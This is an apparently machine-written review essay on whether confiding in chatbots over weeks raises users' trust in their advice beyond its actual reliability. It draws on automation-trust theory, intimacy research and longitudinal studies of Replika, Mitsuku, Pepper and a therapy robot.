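# Self-disclosure to chatbots and the calibration of trust over weeks of use

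## What it means for trust in a chatbot to be calibrated

Trust in a chatbot is calibrated when a user expects its advice to be right about as often as it is. The idea comes from engineering research on autopilots and factory controllers, where operators sometimes trusted a machine too readily and sometimes refused to use one that worked. Unlike those operators, people who use chatbots talk to them about their own lives, often to the same one over weeks or months. Confiding in a chatbot might lead people to trust its advice more than its accuracy warrants. It is hard to tell whether this happens, because most studies measure how much people disclose, how close they feel to the chatbot or how often they follow its advice, but not whether the advice was right.

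Suppose a woman with a back injury from a car accident has talked to an AI assistant most evenings for a month. She first asked about exercises, and by the third week she was telling it about her debts and her troubled marriage. The assistant has a memory that carries information from earlier conversations into later ones, so she never has to start from the beginning. Now the other driver's insurer has offered a settlement, and she asks the assistant whether to sign.

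### Disclosure, trust, reliance and reliability

Self-disclosure here means telling a chatbot personal things. Its breadth is the range of topics, and its depth is how intimate the details are. The woman's disclosure grew in breadth when she moved from talking about exercises to talking about her debts, and in depth when she moved from the sum she owes to how ashamed she is of it. A user can have one without the other, since someone might cover twenty topics in a month and mention nothing that would embarrass them.

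Her trust in the assistant about the settlement is her belief about how likely its answer is to be correct, or good to act on. Reliance is behaviour. She relies on the assistant if she signs because of its answer, or sends the insurer the counter-offer it drafted. Reliability is how often the assistant is right for a given kind of question and user. She can examine her own belief and conduct, but she cannot observe the assistant's reliability and may never be able to, because people who settle a claim seldom learn what it would otherwise have fetched. She gets no ground-truth feedback, meaning that she does not find out afterwards whether a piece of advice was correct.

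Overtrust is trusting advice more than its reliability warrants, while over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong. Either can occur without the other. Suppose an assistant is right 80 times in 100, and its user expects that accuracy but follows every answer because no better source is available. That user will act on 20 wrong answers without overtrusting the assistant. Another user may overtrust it badly and come to no harm because the one answer that mattered happened to be right.

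The distinction between trust and reliance goes back at least to Lee and See's (2004) review *Trust in Automation*, which studies of chatbots still cite for its definitions. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention, which may or may not lead to behaviour. The belief is the useful part for calibration because, unlike a warm feeling, a belief such as "eight answers in ten will be right" can be compared with a score. Lee and See keep reliance out of the definition because an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but then not have the time, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

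Conversely, a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out in its review of how researchers measure trust and reliance. That would describe the injured woman if she cannot pay a lawyer. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study, similarly found that students trusted human experts more but relied more on AI. The students rated the experts as more knowledgeable, but social barriers discouraged them from asking.

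So a record of behaviour is weak evidence about belief. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that chat logs record what users say next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. The woman's log might end with "thanks, that helps", which is equally consistent with her signing that night and with her ringing a lawyer in the morning.

### Trust to confide and trust in advice

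The word "trust" has a second ambiguity, which causes more trouble in chatbot research than the first. It can mean trust to confide, the belief that it is safe to tell the chatbot something, or trust in advice, the belief that what the chatbot says is correct or good to act on. People often have one kind of trust in someone without the other. They may confide in a discreet friend about their marriage but not rely on that friend's advice about insurance law, or follow an accountant's tax advice without wanting to confide in the accountant.

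The word "trust" can cover both feeling safe to confide in a chatbot and relying on its advice. *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* (Ta, Griffith and colleagues, 2020) uses it in the first sense. The study examined Replika, a companion app, which is a chatbot built for ongoing social or emotional contact. The researchers collected 4,434 Google Play reviews, kept the 1,854 that mentioned social support, and sorted these by the kind of support. Trust was a theme within emotional support, which appeared in 44.6% of the reviews. It described freedom to say anything without fear of judgement or retaliation. One reviewer wrote that "Your fear of judgement is absolutely gone". Advice was counted separately as informational support, which appeared in 15.6%. Emotional support was also more common in a follow-up survey of 66 Replika users, where 32 described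 it and 6 described informational support.

The reviews of Replika indicate that many users trusted it in the sense that they felt safe talking to it, which does not mean they believed what it told them. Ta and colleagues suggest that knowing Replika is not human heightened this trust. This makes sense for confiding, but it is no reason to think the advice is good. Although reviewers called the advice useful, nobody checked whether it was sound. The data are also limited because people who liked the app were probably more likely to write reviews, some reviews may be fake, and the researchers could not tell how long each reviewer had used it.

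Lee and See's review helps distinguish trust in a chatbot's advice from trust to confide in it. They sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the system does, including how competent it is), process (how it operates) and purpose (why someone built it, and whether it is well disposed towards the user). Drawing on earlier studies of trust between people, they place expertise under performance, confidentiality and discreetness under process, and loyalty under purpose. Trust in advice ought to rest mainly on performance, which trust to confide does not require. But Lee and See also say that people infer one ground from another, for instance estimating performance from what they understand of the process, so confiding in a chatbot could affect trust in its advice. Theories of intimacy differ on whether it should.

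There is some experimental reason to distinguish trust in a chatbot's warmth from trust in its competence. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) examined how an AI's warmth, and its tailoring of answers to the participant's context, affected trust and reliance. Neither had a detectable effect on reliance, which the researchers measured by a decision participants made before and after the interaction. Of the kinds of trust they measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted the later decision after controlling for the earlier one (β = 0.21, p = 0.04). This is a single result, only slightly below the usual 0.05 significance threshold, but a questionnaire that combined warmth and competence into one trust score would have obscured it.

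Trust to confide can be misplaced in its own right. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, point out that lawyers have a duty of confidentiality and that the law protects what clients tell them from disclosure to third parties. Neither protection covers what people tell a chatbot. One immigration attorney who read transcripts for the audit objected to a chatbot that asked about overstayed visas and arrest history without such safeguards. The injured woman may be right that her assistant will not judge her, but the other side in a lawsuit might still be able to obtain her month of remarks about her back.

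### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. They plot trust against capability, with the diagonal showing where the two match. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and the area below is what they call distrust, which leads to disuse. Later writers often prefer "undertrust", since the problem is more a missed benefit than active suspicion. Their examples of misuse include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit.

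Lee and See describe two properties that trust needs beyond matching capability on average. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function according to how well it works. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows changes in capability as they happen, for instance when the situation changes.

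In an invented example, user A expects 90 right answers in 100 from a chatbot and gets 80. User B expects 80 in 100 on every subject, but B's chatbot gets 95 in 100 right on general facts and 50 in 100 on legal deadlines.

| User and type of question | Expected right, per 100 | Actually right, per 100 | Trust minus reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, all questions | 90 | 80 | +10 |
| B, general facts | 80 | 95 | −15 |
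| B, legal deadlines | 80 | 50 | +30 |

If B asks two questions about general facts for every one about a deadline, the assistant's overall score is (95 + 95 + 50) / 3 = 80, exactly what B expects. A study that compared one trust score with one accuracy score would find A overtrusting and B perfectly calibrated. But B's trust is off by 20 points on average, twice as much as A's, and by 30 on deadline questions, where a mistake could mean losing a legal claim. B's resolution is poor because B trusts the assistant equally on two kinds of question where its accuracy differs by 45 points. A third user who expected 82 on facts and 78 on deadlines would have a little functional specificity but hardly better resolution than B.

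B's average also depends on what B asks. Suppose a dispute comes up and half of B's questions are now about deadlines. The assistant's overall score drops to 72.5, and B overtrusts it by 7.5 points on average, although neither B's expectation nor the assistant's accuracy on either subject has changed. This seems relevant to confiding, because a user whose conversations drift over a month from general questions to personal and legal ones could start to overtrust the assistant simply by keeping the same expectation. Calibrated trust therefore has to match the assistant's reliability on each type of question.

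Some users say they vary their trust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about plausible but false answers from ChatGPT. About 11% described adjusting their trust to the situation. One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70 to 80% when the answer has to be correct. Higher stakes should change reliance, meaning how much the user checks before acting, but they don't make the chatbot less accurate. Its answer about a deadline is no more likely to be wrong because more money depends on it. Ryser and colleagues are therefore too generous in reading answers like this as context-sensitive calibration. Another participant refused to trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions, especially in fields they knew nothing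 about, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases. This is closer to functional specificity, but the survey did not test any answers, so we don't know whether this participant's trust matches the chatbot's accuracy in those fields.

### Why reliability is not one number

In practice, how often the assistant is right depends on the subject, how many times it has to succeed, and who is asking, so one can't simply look up a figure like the example's "right 80 times in 100".

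A chatbot's reliability depends on the subject, and its failures in law are not what one would guess from its record on general facts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that one public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving invented or misdescribed legal authorities, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker includes only failures that somebody caught, and there is no total to divide them by, so it doesn't give an error rate. Escher and colleagues come closer to the settlement case. They ran 65 scenarios, drawn from real court decisions about unlicensed legal help, through 23 models, and had four attorneys review ten conversations each. The two who worked in personal injury found chatbots recommending opening demands that were too low. One noted that lay people "just focus on broken bones" and that some chatbots never asked car-accident victims about neurological injury. The attorneys'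 review doesn't give an error rate either, and the audit's large automated counts measure whether a model gave legal advice, not whether the advice was correct.

In the same audit, 22 of the 23 models became less likely to recommend seeing a lawyer between the first and second message of a conversation, with a median drop of 12.6 percentage points. This bears on temporal specificity because a user who judged the assistant's caution by its first reply would be wrong by the second. The test conversations were three turns long and began with no history, so they don't show what happens after a month.

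A person who uses an assistant for weeks needs many right answers, and a single-try score describes one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related prompts. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related versions of a question. Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). These percentages do not carry over to settlement advice, because the researchers chose questions that some model had already failed, and most of the errors concerned images. Still, believing that an assistant is right 97% of the time is different from believing that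 one can count on it all month, and the evidence for the first belief can be much better.

How well a chatbot performs also depends on the user. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks overstate how well models will serve people without lawyers. In benchmark questions, experts have already put the relevant facts in order and removed the irrelevant ones. People who represent themselves leave facts out, bury them in a long story, or bring mistaken ideas about the law. As a small demonstration, Lou and Shin added typing errors or irrelevant sentences to 100 multiple-choice law questions and found that accuracy generally fell, though unevenly across the three models. Those models were small and are now old, and Lou and Shin present the test only as a primer, but their argument about missing facts does not depend on it. Even a stronger model cannot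 take account of headaches that the injured woman never mentioned, unless it asks about them.

Disclosure might make a chatbot more reliable, at least for some questions, by supplying details that the answer depends on. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives an example of a good answer to a question about housing law. In it, the chatbot explains that deadlines depend on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and the forum, and asks for the user's location and notice date before stating one. A chatbot that already had those details could give a better answer at once.

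### When trust ought to rise

If a chatbot's reliability can rise, trust in it should be able to rise too. A new user who expects 60 right answers in 100, watches the assistant get 80, and ends the month expecting 80 has formed a more accurate expectation. Keeping that user's expectation at 60 would also be a failure of calibration, and a serious one if it led the user to ignore a correct warning about a deadline. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), on risk warnings for health questions, argues that lowering trust may lead people to avoid the tool entirely instead of making better decisions. Trusting people are also not necessarily careless. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low.

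Falling trust is equally ambiguous. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, a participant who had seen one example of a false answer wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". The example may have corrected that person's excessive trust, or it may have outweighed years of good answers. We can't tell which from the survey, because it has no figure for how often the answers were right.

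The injured woman might have expected 60 good answers in 100 during her first week and 85 by the time the settlement offer arrived. If the assistant is right about settlements 85 times in 100 for someone in her position, her trust has become well calibrated over the month. If it is right only 50 times in 100, her trust is 35 points too high. She would give the same answers to a weekly trust questionnaire in both cases.

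## Why confiding might raise trust, and why it might not

If the injured woman trusts her assistant more after a month, her confiding in it could be part of the reason. She tells it something personal, and its reply seems to reflect what she said. She feels understood, and closer to it. She then believes its advice more readily, even on matters unrelated to her feelings, and eventually acts on it. Psychologists have studied the early steps of this process for decades, mostly between people, and have found fairly good support for them. Much less evidence supports the step from feeling close to believing factual or practical advice, and the worry about overtrust depends on that step.

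An effect also tends to weaken as it passes through more steps. Disclosure might lead to a responsive reply, then closeness, then trust in advice, and finally reliance. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an increase of one standard deviation in each of these raises the next by half a standard deviation. Over the four steps, the same increase in disclosure would raise reliance by 0.5⁴, or about 0.06 of a standard deviation. If closeness raised trust in advice by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the total would drop to about 0.01. This calculation ignores repetition and any other route from disclosure to trust. The woman talks to her assistant most evenings, and small effects might add up over a month or level off after a few days.

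### From disclosure to closeness

Altman and Taylor's 1973 book *Social Penetration* gave the classic account of how people get to know each other. They start with safe topics, then gradually cover a wider range and share more intimate things. Along the way they weigh the benefits of the exchange against drawbacks such as embarrassment, and they disclose more if the benefits seem greater. A chatbot is available at any hour and cannot get bored, so the drawbacks seem small and a user might reach intimate topics sooner than with a person.

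In *Self-Disclosure and Liking*, a 1994 meta-analysis of human studies, Collins and Miller found that people tend to like those who disclose intimately, disclose more to those they already like, and come to like those to whom they have disclosed. The suspected route from confiding to trust depends on the third effect, because the user is the one confiding, but that effect is on liking, not on trust in advice.

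Closeness can grow quickly. In *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness*, Aron, Melinat and colleagues (1997) paired students who were strangers and gave each pair 45 minutes of either small talk or increasingly personal tasks. In the first study, with 50 pairs, closeness averaged 4.06 on a seven-point scale after the personal tasks and 3.25 after small talk, a difference of 0.88 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. But they thought the procedure was unlikely to produce loyalty or dependence, which may take longer to develop. Both partners disclosed, and the tasks included other behaviour associated with intimacy, so we can't attribute the result to confiding alone.

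Reis and Shaver's 1988 model of intimacy puts more weight on the reply. Closeness grows when someone discloses something and the response makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) apply the model to chatbots and conclude that it fits at least some users, who disclose things and find the replies understanding. The model depends on the user's perception of being understood, which may take very little to produce. ELIZA, a 1966 program, mostly rephrased whatever people typed, as a therapist might, and some of them felt that it truly understood them. The injured woman's sense of being understood is therefore poor evidence that her assistant has understood the facts of her claim.

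A warm tone doesn't guarantee that people will find a chatbot responsive or likeable. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which people talked for 20 minutes with a person face to face, a person online, or a Replika chatbot. The chatbot conversations had the most positive tone, but participants found the human partners more responsive and likeable. One explanation is that attention is less rewarding when it is unconditional.

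In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of Aron's procedure with an AI partner, a 15-minute text version with 492 students. The partner's answers came either from people or from PaLM 2, an older Google language model. Closeness rose by about one point on a nine-step scale even among students who knew they were dealing with an AI. But the researchers had prepared every answer in advance, so no partner was responding to what the student had said. Closeness apparently grew without responsive replies, which is a problem for the model unless the students took generic answers for responsive ones.

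The same experiment offers little support for the idea that users feel closer because they themselves confide. Among students who answered personal questions and believed their partner was human, closeness was higher when the partner disclosed more, but it had no significant association with the students' own disclosure (a correlation of 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.27). The measure of disclosure was crude, because it counted words about oneself, emotions and social life, and a person can reveal something intimate in a few plain words. Kleinert and colleagues had also planned to measure trust with a game played for real money, but they dropped it because 47.4% of the students transferred the maximum, which left too little variation to analyse.

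People may feel close to someone who never replies to them. In their 1956 essay *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction*, Horton and Wohl described television viewers who felt they knew a host who could not know them. This is a parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond with a figure that cannot return it as a person would. Horton and Wohl observed that viewers might come to see such a host as a friend and even a counsellor, so the concept has included the idea that people can take advice from such a figure since the beginning. But they did not test whether viewers believed the host on matters of fact. Unlike a television host, a chatbot also answers the user, and its answers depend on what the user has told it.

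### When the chatbot discloses too

Some experiments study trust more directly by varying what the chatbot reveals about itself. In *My Name is Alexa. What's Your Name?*, Saffarizadeh, Keil and colleagues (2024) built text and voice assistants and ran two randomized experiments. In the reciprocal condition, the assistant gave information about itself in the expectation that the user would do the same. This led users to see it as more humanlike (anthropomorphism), which was associated with higher ratings of two kinds of trustworthiness. Cognition-based trustworthiness rests on reasons to think someone is competent and dependable, while affect-based trustworthiness rests on a sense of their care and goodwill. Anthropomorphism accounted for the entire effect of reciprocal disclosure on both.

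The finding about cognition-based trustworthiness is more worrying for calibration. An assistant does not become more competent by telling the user about itself, so any rise in perceived competence was unjustified if its answers were no better.

Because Saffarizadeh and colleagues randomized the assistant's disclosure, they can conclude that it caused users to see the assistant as more humanlike. The evidence that this perception then made the assistant seem more trustworthy is weaker. Users who saw the assistant as humanlike may also have enjoyed the conversation more, for example, and that enjoyment could have raised their ratings. A statistical model of mediation cannot rule this out unless the researchers measured all the relevant factors. The experiments also varied the assistant's disclosure and not the user's, so they can't isolate how confiding affects the person who confides. They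 measured trust after one interaction, and trust might be different after thirty.

Smaller experiments give mixed evidence. In *You Go First* (2023), 86 people talked to a chatbot operated by a hidden human. They trusted it more and found it more empathetic when it disclosed things in return, but they felt no more friendship towards it. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that closeness wasn't the only reason trust rose. Repeated contact may also raise trust by itself. In *Trusting strangers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people talk online in two phases. Trust and liking were higher in the second phase under every condition, including the one without reciprocal disclosure. A rise in trust from one week to the next is therefore weak evidence that confiding caused it.

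Research on counselling gives another reason for caution. In their meta-analysis *The impact of counselor self-disclosure on clients*, Henretty, Currier and colleagues (2014) conclude that counsellors who disclose may build rapport and draw more disclosure from clients. But the effects varied with factors that included whether the researchers were biased for or against the practice.

### From closeness to trust in advice

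Research on persuasion gives the best theoretical reason to expect closeness to affect belief. In a 1951 experiment, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. More students moved towards an article's position when they thought the source was trustworthy, but the difference had mostly disappeared about four weeks later. Hovland, Janis and Kelley later divided credibility into expertise (whether the source knows the truth) and trustworthiness (whether the source is willing to tell it).

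Closeness seems more likely to affect trustworthiness in this sense than to affect expertise. It might persuade the woman that the assistant is on her side, which would matter a lot if her main fear was that it favoured the insurer. But an assistant could be on her side and still not know what a claim like hers is worth.

Feeling understood is a somewhat better reason to trust an assistant when the answer depends on personal details. When a user asks whether to settle a legal claim now, she has a reason to trust the answer more if the assistant really has taken her debts and symptoms into account. She has no such reason when she asks how the courts in her state treat late claims, because her personal details don't improve the assistant's knowledge of the law. Closeness would lead to overtrust if it made her trust the assistant more on that question too.

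In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked participants what mental capacities they attributed to a language model, the kind of system behind modern chatbots. Participants then made decisions that they could revise after seeing a model's advice. Those who attributed more intelligence to the model took its advice more, while those who attributed more experience to it, such as emotions, took its advice less. If confiding mainly makes a chatbot seem to have feelings, these results give no reason to expect people to trust what it says more. However, the evidence is correlational, and the study was not about confiding.

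This is hard to reconcile with the finding that a more humanlike assistant also seems more trustworthy on cognitive grounds. "Humanlike" may be too broad a term, covering apparent abilities both to think and to feel, when only the ability to think supports trust in advice. Or people may rate a friendly assistant highly on a questionnaire but ignore it when making a decision. *Personalized to Persuade* found no detectable effect of warmth on reliance, which is at least consistent with the second explanation.

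Calling a model a companion has not had a simple effect on reliance either. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) showed 470 people either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video led people to credit the models with more mental capacities. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a task in which participants looked up facts with a model's help. The effects on reliance were mixed, and the one they emphasise is that the machine video made people less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. Watching a short video is very different from a month of companionship, so these results tell us more about first impressions than about the injured woman.

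Closeness might still affect how much people trust an assistant's advice. A person who has come to depend on an assistant emotionally might find it painful to doubt its advice, or might stop asking anyone else for advice. These are hypotheses about long relationships, which few of the experiments have studied.

### Other explanations

People may confide in a chatbot because nothing is at stake. A passenger might tell a stranger on a train what she has never told her sister, because she will not see the stranger again. She doesn't have to trust the stranger's judgment to do so. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) tested this idea with chatbots in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*. They assigned 127 people in the United States to either a chatbot that introduced itself as a friendly stranger and said it would forget the conversation, or one that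 introduced itself as a companion and said it would remember. Everyone had two chats about a day apart, one about loneliness and relationships and the other about hobbies and tastes. The chats typically lasted three minutes.

When participants discussed loneliness first, they felt more comfortable disclosing to the stranger than to the companion (about 5.9 versus 5.2 on a seven-point scale). One participant explained, "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info". When they discussed hobbies first, comfort did not differ significantly between the two, and people enjoyed the later conversation about loneliness more with the companion (5.70 versus 4.77). A relationship therefore doesn't seem necessary for confiding, although starting with a lighter topic may make a companion easier to talk to. Average closeness also rose slightly between sessions, from 2.60 to 2.89, even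 though half the participants were talking to a chatbot that presented itself as a stranger.

Cox and colleagues did not measure trust in advice. They also did not inspect what people wrote, so we don't know whether the more comfortable participants revealed anything more intimate. They logged every conversation for debugging and word counts, including those with the chatbot that promised to forget. The promise that made participants more comfortable was therefore false, and they could not have learned this from the chat.

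Trust may also come before disclosure. Collins and Miller found that people disclose more to those they already like, which fits this order. Someone who thinks an assistant gives good advice also has a practical reason to supply the details it needs. The woman may have mentioned her debts because the back exercises had worked. A survey would then show that people who disclose more also trust the advice more, but this would not show that disclosure had raised their trust.

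A third factor, the belief that chatbots can be intelligent, could produce the same pattern. Cox and colleagues asked participants how strongly they held this belief, and each extra point was associated with about 0.3 of a point more closeness. Colombatto and colleagues found that attributing intelligence to a model is associated with taking its advice. Closeness and advice-taking could therefore be correlated across users because both are higher among people who think chatbots are intelligent, even if neither affects the other.

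Confiding might also raise trust regardless of how the chatbot replies. According to Bem's self-perception theory, set out in full in 1972, people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, especially when they have no strong feelings to go on. The woman might conclude, without quite putting it into words, that she must trust the assistant because she has told it about her marriage. This seems plausible for chatbots, since many people have no settled view of them, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. In the AI version of Aron's procedure, students' own disclosure correlated only weakly with closeness, which is not encouraging, although closeness is not the same as trust. The theory could also explain why confiding might not raise trust, because people infer less about their attitudes when their behaviour has an obvious outside cause, such as "I only told it because it's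 a machine".

Any effect might fade as the chatbot becomes familiar. Smith and colleagues draw on self-expansion theory, which holds that new relationships are exciting partly because each person has so much to learn about the other. They argue that a chatbot may lose its novelty sooner than a person would, because it adapts to its user and contributes little of its own, and they cite studies in which new users' interest or use declined over weeks. But users may keep trusting a chatbot's advice after the excitement fades, just as people trust calculators without being excited by them.

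Familiarity also gives a user more chances to catch mistakes. Some Replika users have complained about having to remind the chatbot of their names and interests. The injured woman knows her own life, so she will notice at once if her assistant mixes up her sister and her daughter, but she is much less likely to notice if it gets the law wrong. A better memory will reduce the mistakes she can notice, whether or not the assistant has become any better at law. After a month in which it gets the details of her life right, she may take that as evidence that it is right about other things too.

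### What each account predicts over weeks of use

The accounts differ most in the order of events and in which kinds of advice people come to trust. In one account in the table, disclosure may raise trust legitimately, because the details people share improve the assistant's answers.

| Account | What should happen over the weeks | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness raises trust in advice | Disclosure and responsive replies come first, then closeness, then trust, even on questions where personal details don't help | Closeness grows but trust in factual advice stays flat |
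| Trust comes first | Trust rises before disclosure deepens | Prompting people at random to disclose more raises their trust |
| Nothing is at stake | People disclose deeply from the start, and trust in advice hardly moves | Trust in advice climbs as disclosure deepens |
| Self-perception | Trust rises after disclosure, even when the replies are bland | Trust rises only after responsive replies |
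| Novelty wears off | Closeness and use peak early, and any trust that rests on them falls too | Trust keeps rising after the excitement has gone |
| Faults emerge | Trust falls on subjects where the user can see mistakes | Trust survives repeated, visible mistakes |
| Disclosure improves the answers | Trust and reliability rise together on questions that depend on personal details | Trust rises while reliability stays the same |

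Several of these explanations could be true at once, even for the same person. If closeness added ten points to a user's trust in the assistant's legal advice while its visible mistakes subtracted ten, her weekly scores would stay flat and a researcher might conclude that nothing had affected her trust. Averages across users could also hide changes if some people grow closer to their assistant while others get bored with it.

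It would help to ask her separately how much she trusts the assistant on when to go back to work, where it now knows about her back and her job, and on points of law. If her trust rose by 15 points over the month on going back to work but did not change on points of law, that would fit the account in which disclosure improves the answers, though someone would still have to check that they had improved. If it rose by 15 points on both, better information about her could not explain the rise on points of law, and closeness or self-perception would become a more likely explanation.

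## Studies that follow users over weeks

Several research groups have followed chatbot users for weeks to see whether they confide more in the chatbot and grow closer to it. Their results conflict. Some users told the chatbot more over time and became attached to it, while others lost interest after a few conversations. A few groups also asked users about trust, but none checked whether the chatbot's advice was right, so their results can't show whether anyone trusted it too much.

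### Replika, Mitsuku and Pepper

Most of the evidence that closeness builds gradually comes from Replika users. In a 2022 study, researchers interviewed 25 of them over 12 weeks and found that relationships formed slowly, mostly as social penetration theory predicts. Some users began to confide much sooner than others. They seemed to grow closer to Replika when it could do many different things with them and when it met a need for company or self-reflection. Technical faults and unpredictable behaviour held some relationships back and ended others.

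A 2023 study of 28 people, who answered biweekly questionnaires for 12 weeks, suggests that disclosure is hard to measure. People covered a wide range of topics, from emotional problems to everyday activities, and could experience a chat about their day, or a shared fantasy, as intimate. The range of topics could narrow as the relationship matured, so a researcher who counted topics might conclude that a user was withdrawing when the user had only settled on the few subjects that mattered. The amount of use is also ambiguous, since earlier interviews suggested that people may talk to a chatbot less often once the relationship is stable but still value it.

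Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis got nearly the opposite result with Mitsuku, a social chatbot now called Kuki. They had 118 people, mostly students, chat with it seven times over three weeks, for at least five minutes each time, and fill in a questionnaire after every chat. Participants' ratings of attraction, intimacy, interaction quality and their own disclosure fell, and they felt little friendship towards Mitsuku. Van Zundert's *Interview on chatbots* (2019) reports the researchers' explanation that Mitsuku repeated itself, barely recalled earlier chats and sometimes gave incomprehensible or inappropriate replies. It also kept reminding people that it was a robot.

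But the transcripts don't clearly show people confiding less. Croes, Antheunis and colleagues (2022), in *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other*, coded all seven conversations of 60 randomly chosen participants. About a quarter of what participants wrote disclosed something personal, and this share did not change significantly over the three weeks. Disclosure by the chatbot, Mitsuku, fell from 28% of its utterances in the first chat to 20% in the last. A sample of 60 might miss a small decline. Still, participants may have reported disclosing less partly because they were enjoying the chats less. The decline in interest therefore seems better supported than the decline in disclosure.

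Participants also disclosed more in conversations where Mitsuku asked more questions, and gave more intimate answers when its questions were more intimate. This relationship was present from the start and did not strengthen over time. A chatbot can apparently get people to say personal things by asking, even if no closeness has developed.

In *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships*, Laban, Kappas and colleagues (2023) used only questions to elicit disclosure and found that it rose over time. Thirty-nine British adults talked over Zoom with Pepper, a humanoid robot, ten times in five weeks. In each session of five to ten minutes, Pepper asked three questions, mostly about a set topic such as work, money, relationships or mental health. The average answer grew by about two seconds and five words with each session. On the fitted trend, someone who gave 46-word answers in the first session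 would give 90-word answers in the tenth. Participants' ratings of their own disclosure rose more modestly, by 0.07 points a session on a seven-point scale.

Longer answers aren't necessarily more intimate. The study also had no comparison group that talked to a person or kept a diary, so participants may have been getting used to Zoom interviews rather than to Pepper in particular.

The most interesting result for calibration is that Pepper came to seem more capable as the weeks passed, although it was no more able in the tenth session than in the first. A hidden experimenter controlled it and could choose only from prepared replies, such as "I understand" and "I am sorry to hear that". Participants' ratings of its communication skills rose slightly, by 0.03 points a session on a seven-point scale, and their ratings of its capacity to plan and act rose by about one point a session on a 100-point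 scale. Perhaps they had learned how to talk to it, so the conversations went better. A system can come to seem more capable through repeated contact alone, though neither rating concerns the accuracy of advice, and Pepper gave none.

### Why the results conflict

*Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of one explanation, that better systems draw out more disclosure. Twenty-six students did two weeks of daily exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. The same language model, GPT-3.5, guided all of them, but 14 used it through Blossom, a small crocheted robot in their home, and the other 12 through an ordinary chatbot.

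Coders then judged how intimately each reply revealed opinions, judgments or emotions. The share of highly intimate replies rose from 27% on the first day to 42% on the last in the robot group, and fell from 20% to 12% in the chatbot group. Disclosure of personal facts did not change significantly in either group.

| Study | Who chose the system | What people did | How researchers judged disclosure | Change over time |
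|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika interviews | Users | Everyday use for 12 weeks | Users' own accounts | Generally deepened, at very different speeds |
| Mitsuku | Researchers | Seven free chats of at least 5 minutes | Questionnaires and coded transcripts | Fell in the questionnaires, no significant change in the transcripts |
| Pepper (Laban and colleagues) | Researchers | Ten interviews of 5–10 minutes | Length of answers and questionnaires | Rose |
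| Blossom robot (Kian and colleagues) | Researchers | Daily exercises of about 30 minutes | Coded transcripts | Rose |
| Chatbot (Kian and colleagues) | Researchers | The same exercises | Coded transcripts | Fell |

Language quality can't explain the difference between the two groups of students, because both used the same model and exercises. It can't easily explain the contrast between Mitsuku and Pepper either, since Mitsuku could attempt a reply to anything, whereas Pepper mostly offered stock sympathy. But Pepper controlled the conversation, so it had few chances to say something absurd. Visible mistakes may put people off more than a limited range of replies does.

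A physical body might matter, since people disclosed more over time to both robots. I would not put much weight on this, though. -

Blossom also spoke aloud, the groups were very small, and the comparison used data from two of the fifteen days. Participants met Pepper only on a screen.

Choice may matter more for attachment than for disclosure. It seems a natural explanation for the bonds with Replika, whose users had presumably wanted a companion, while the students were following a schedule. But Laban and colleagues also assigned the robot to their participants, and disclosure still rose, so people need not have chosen a system to tell it more.

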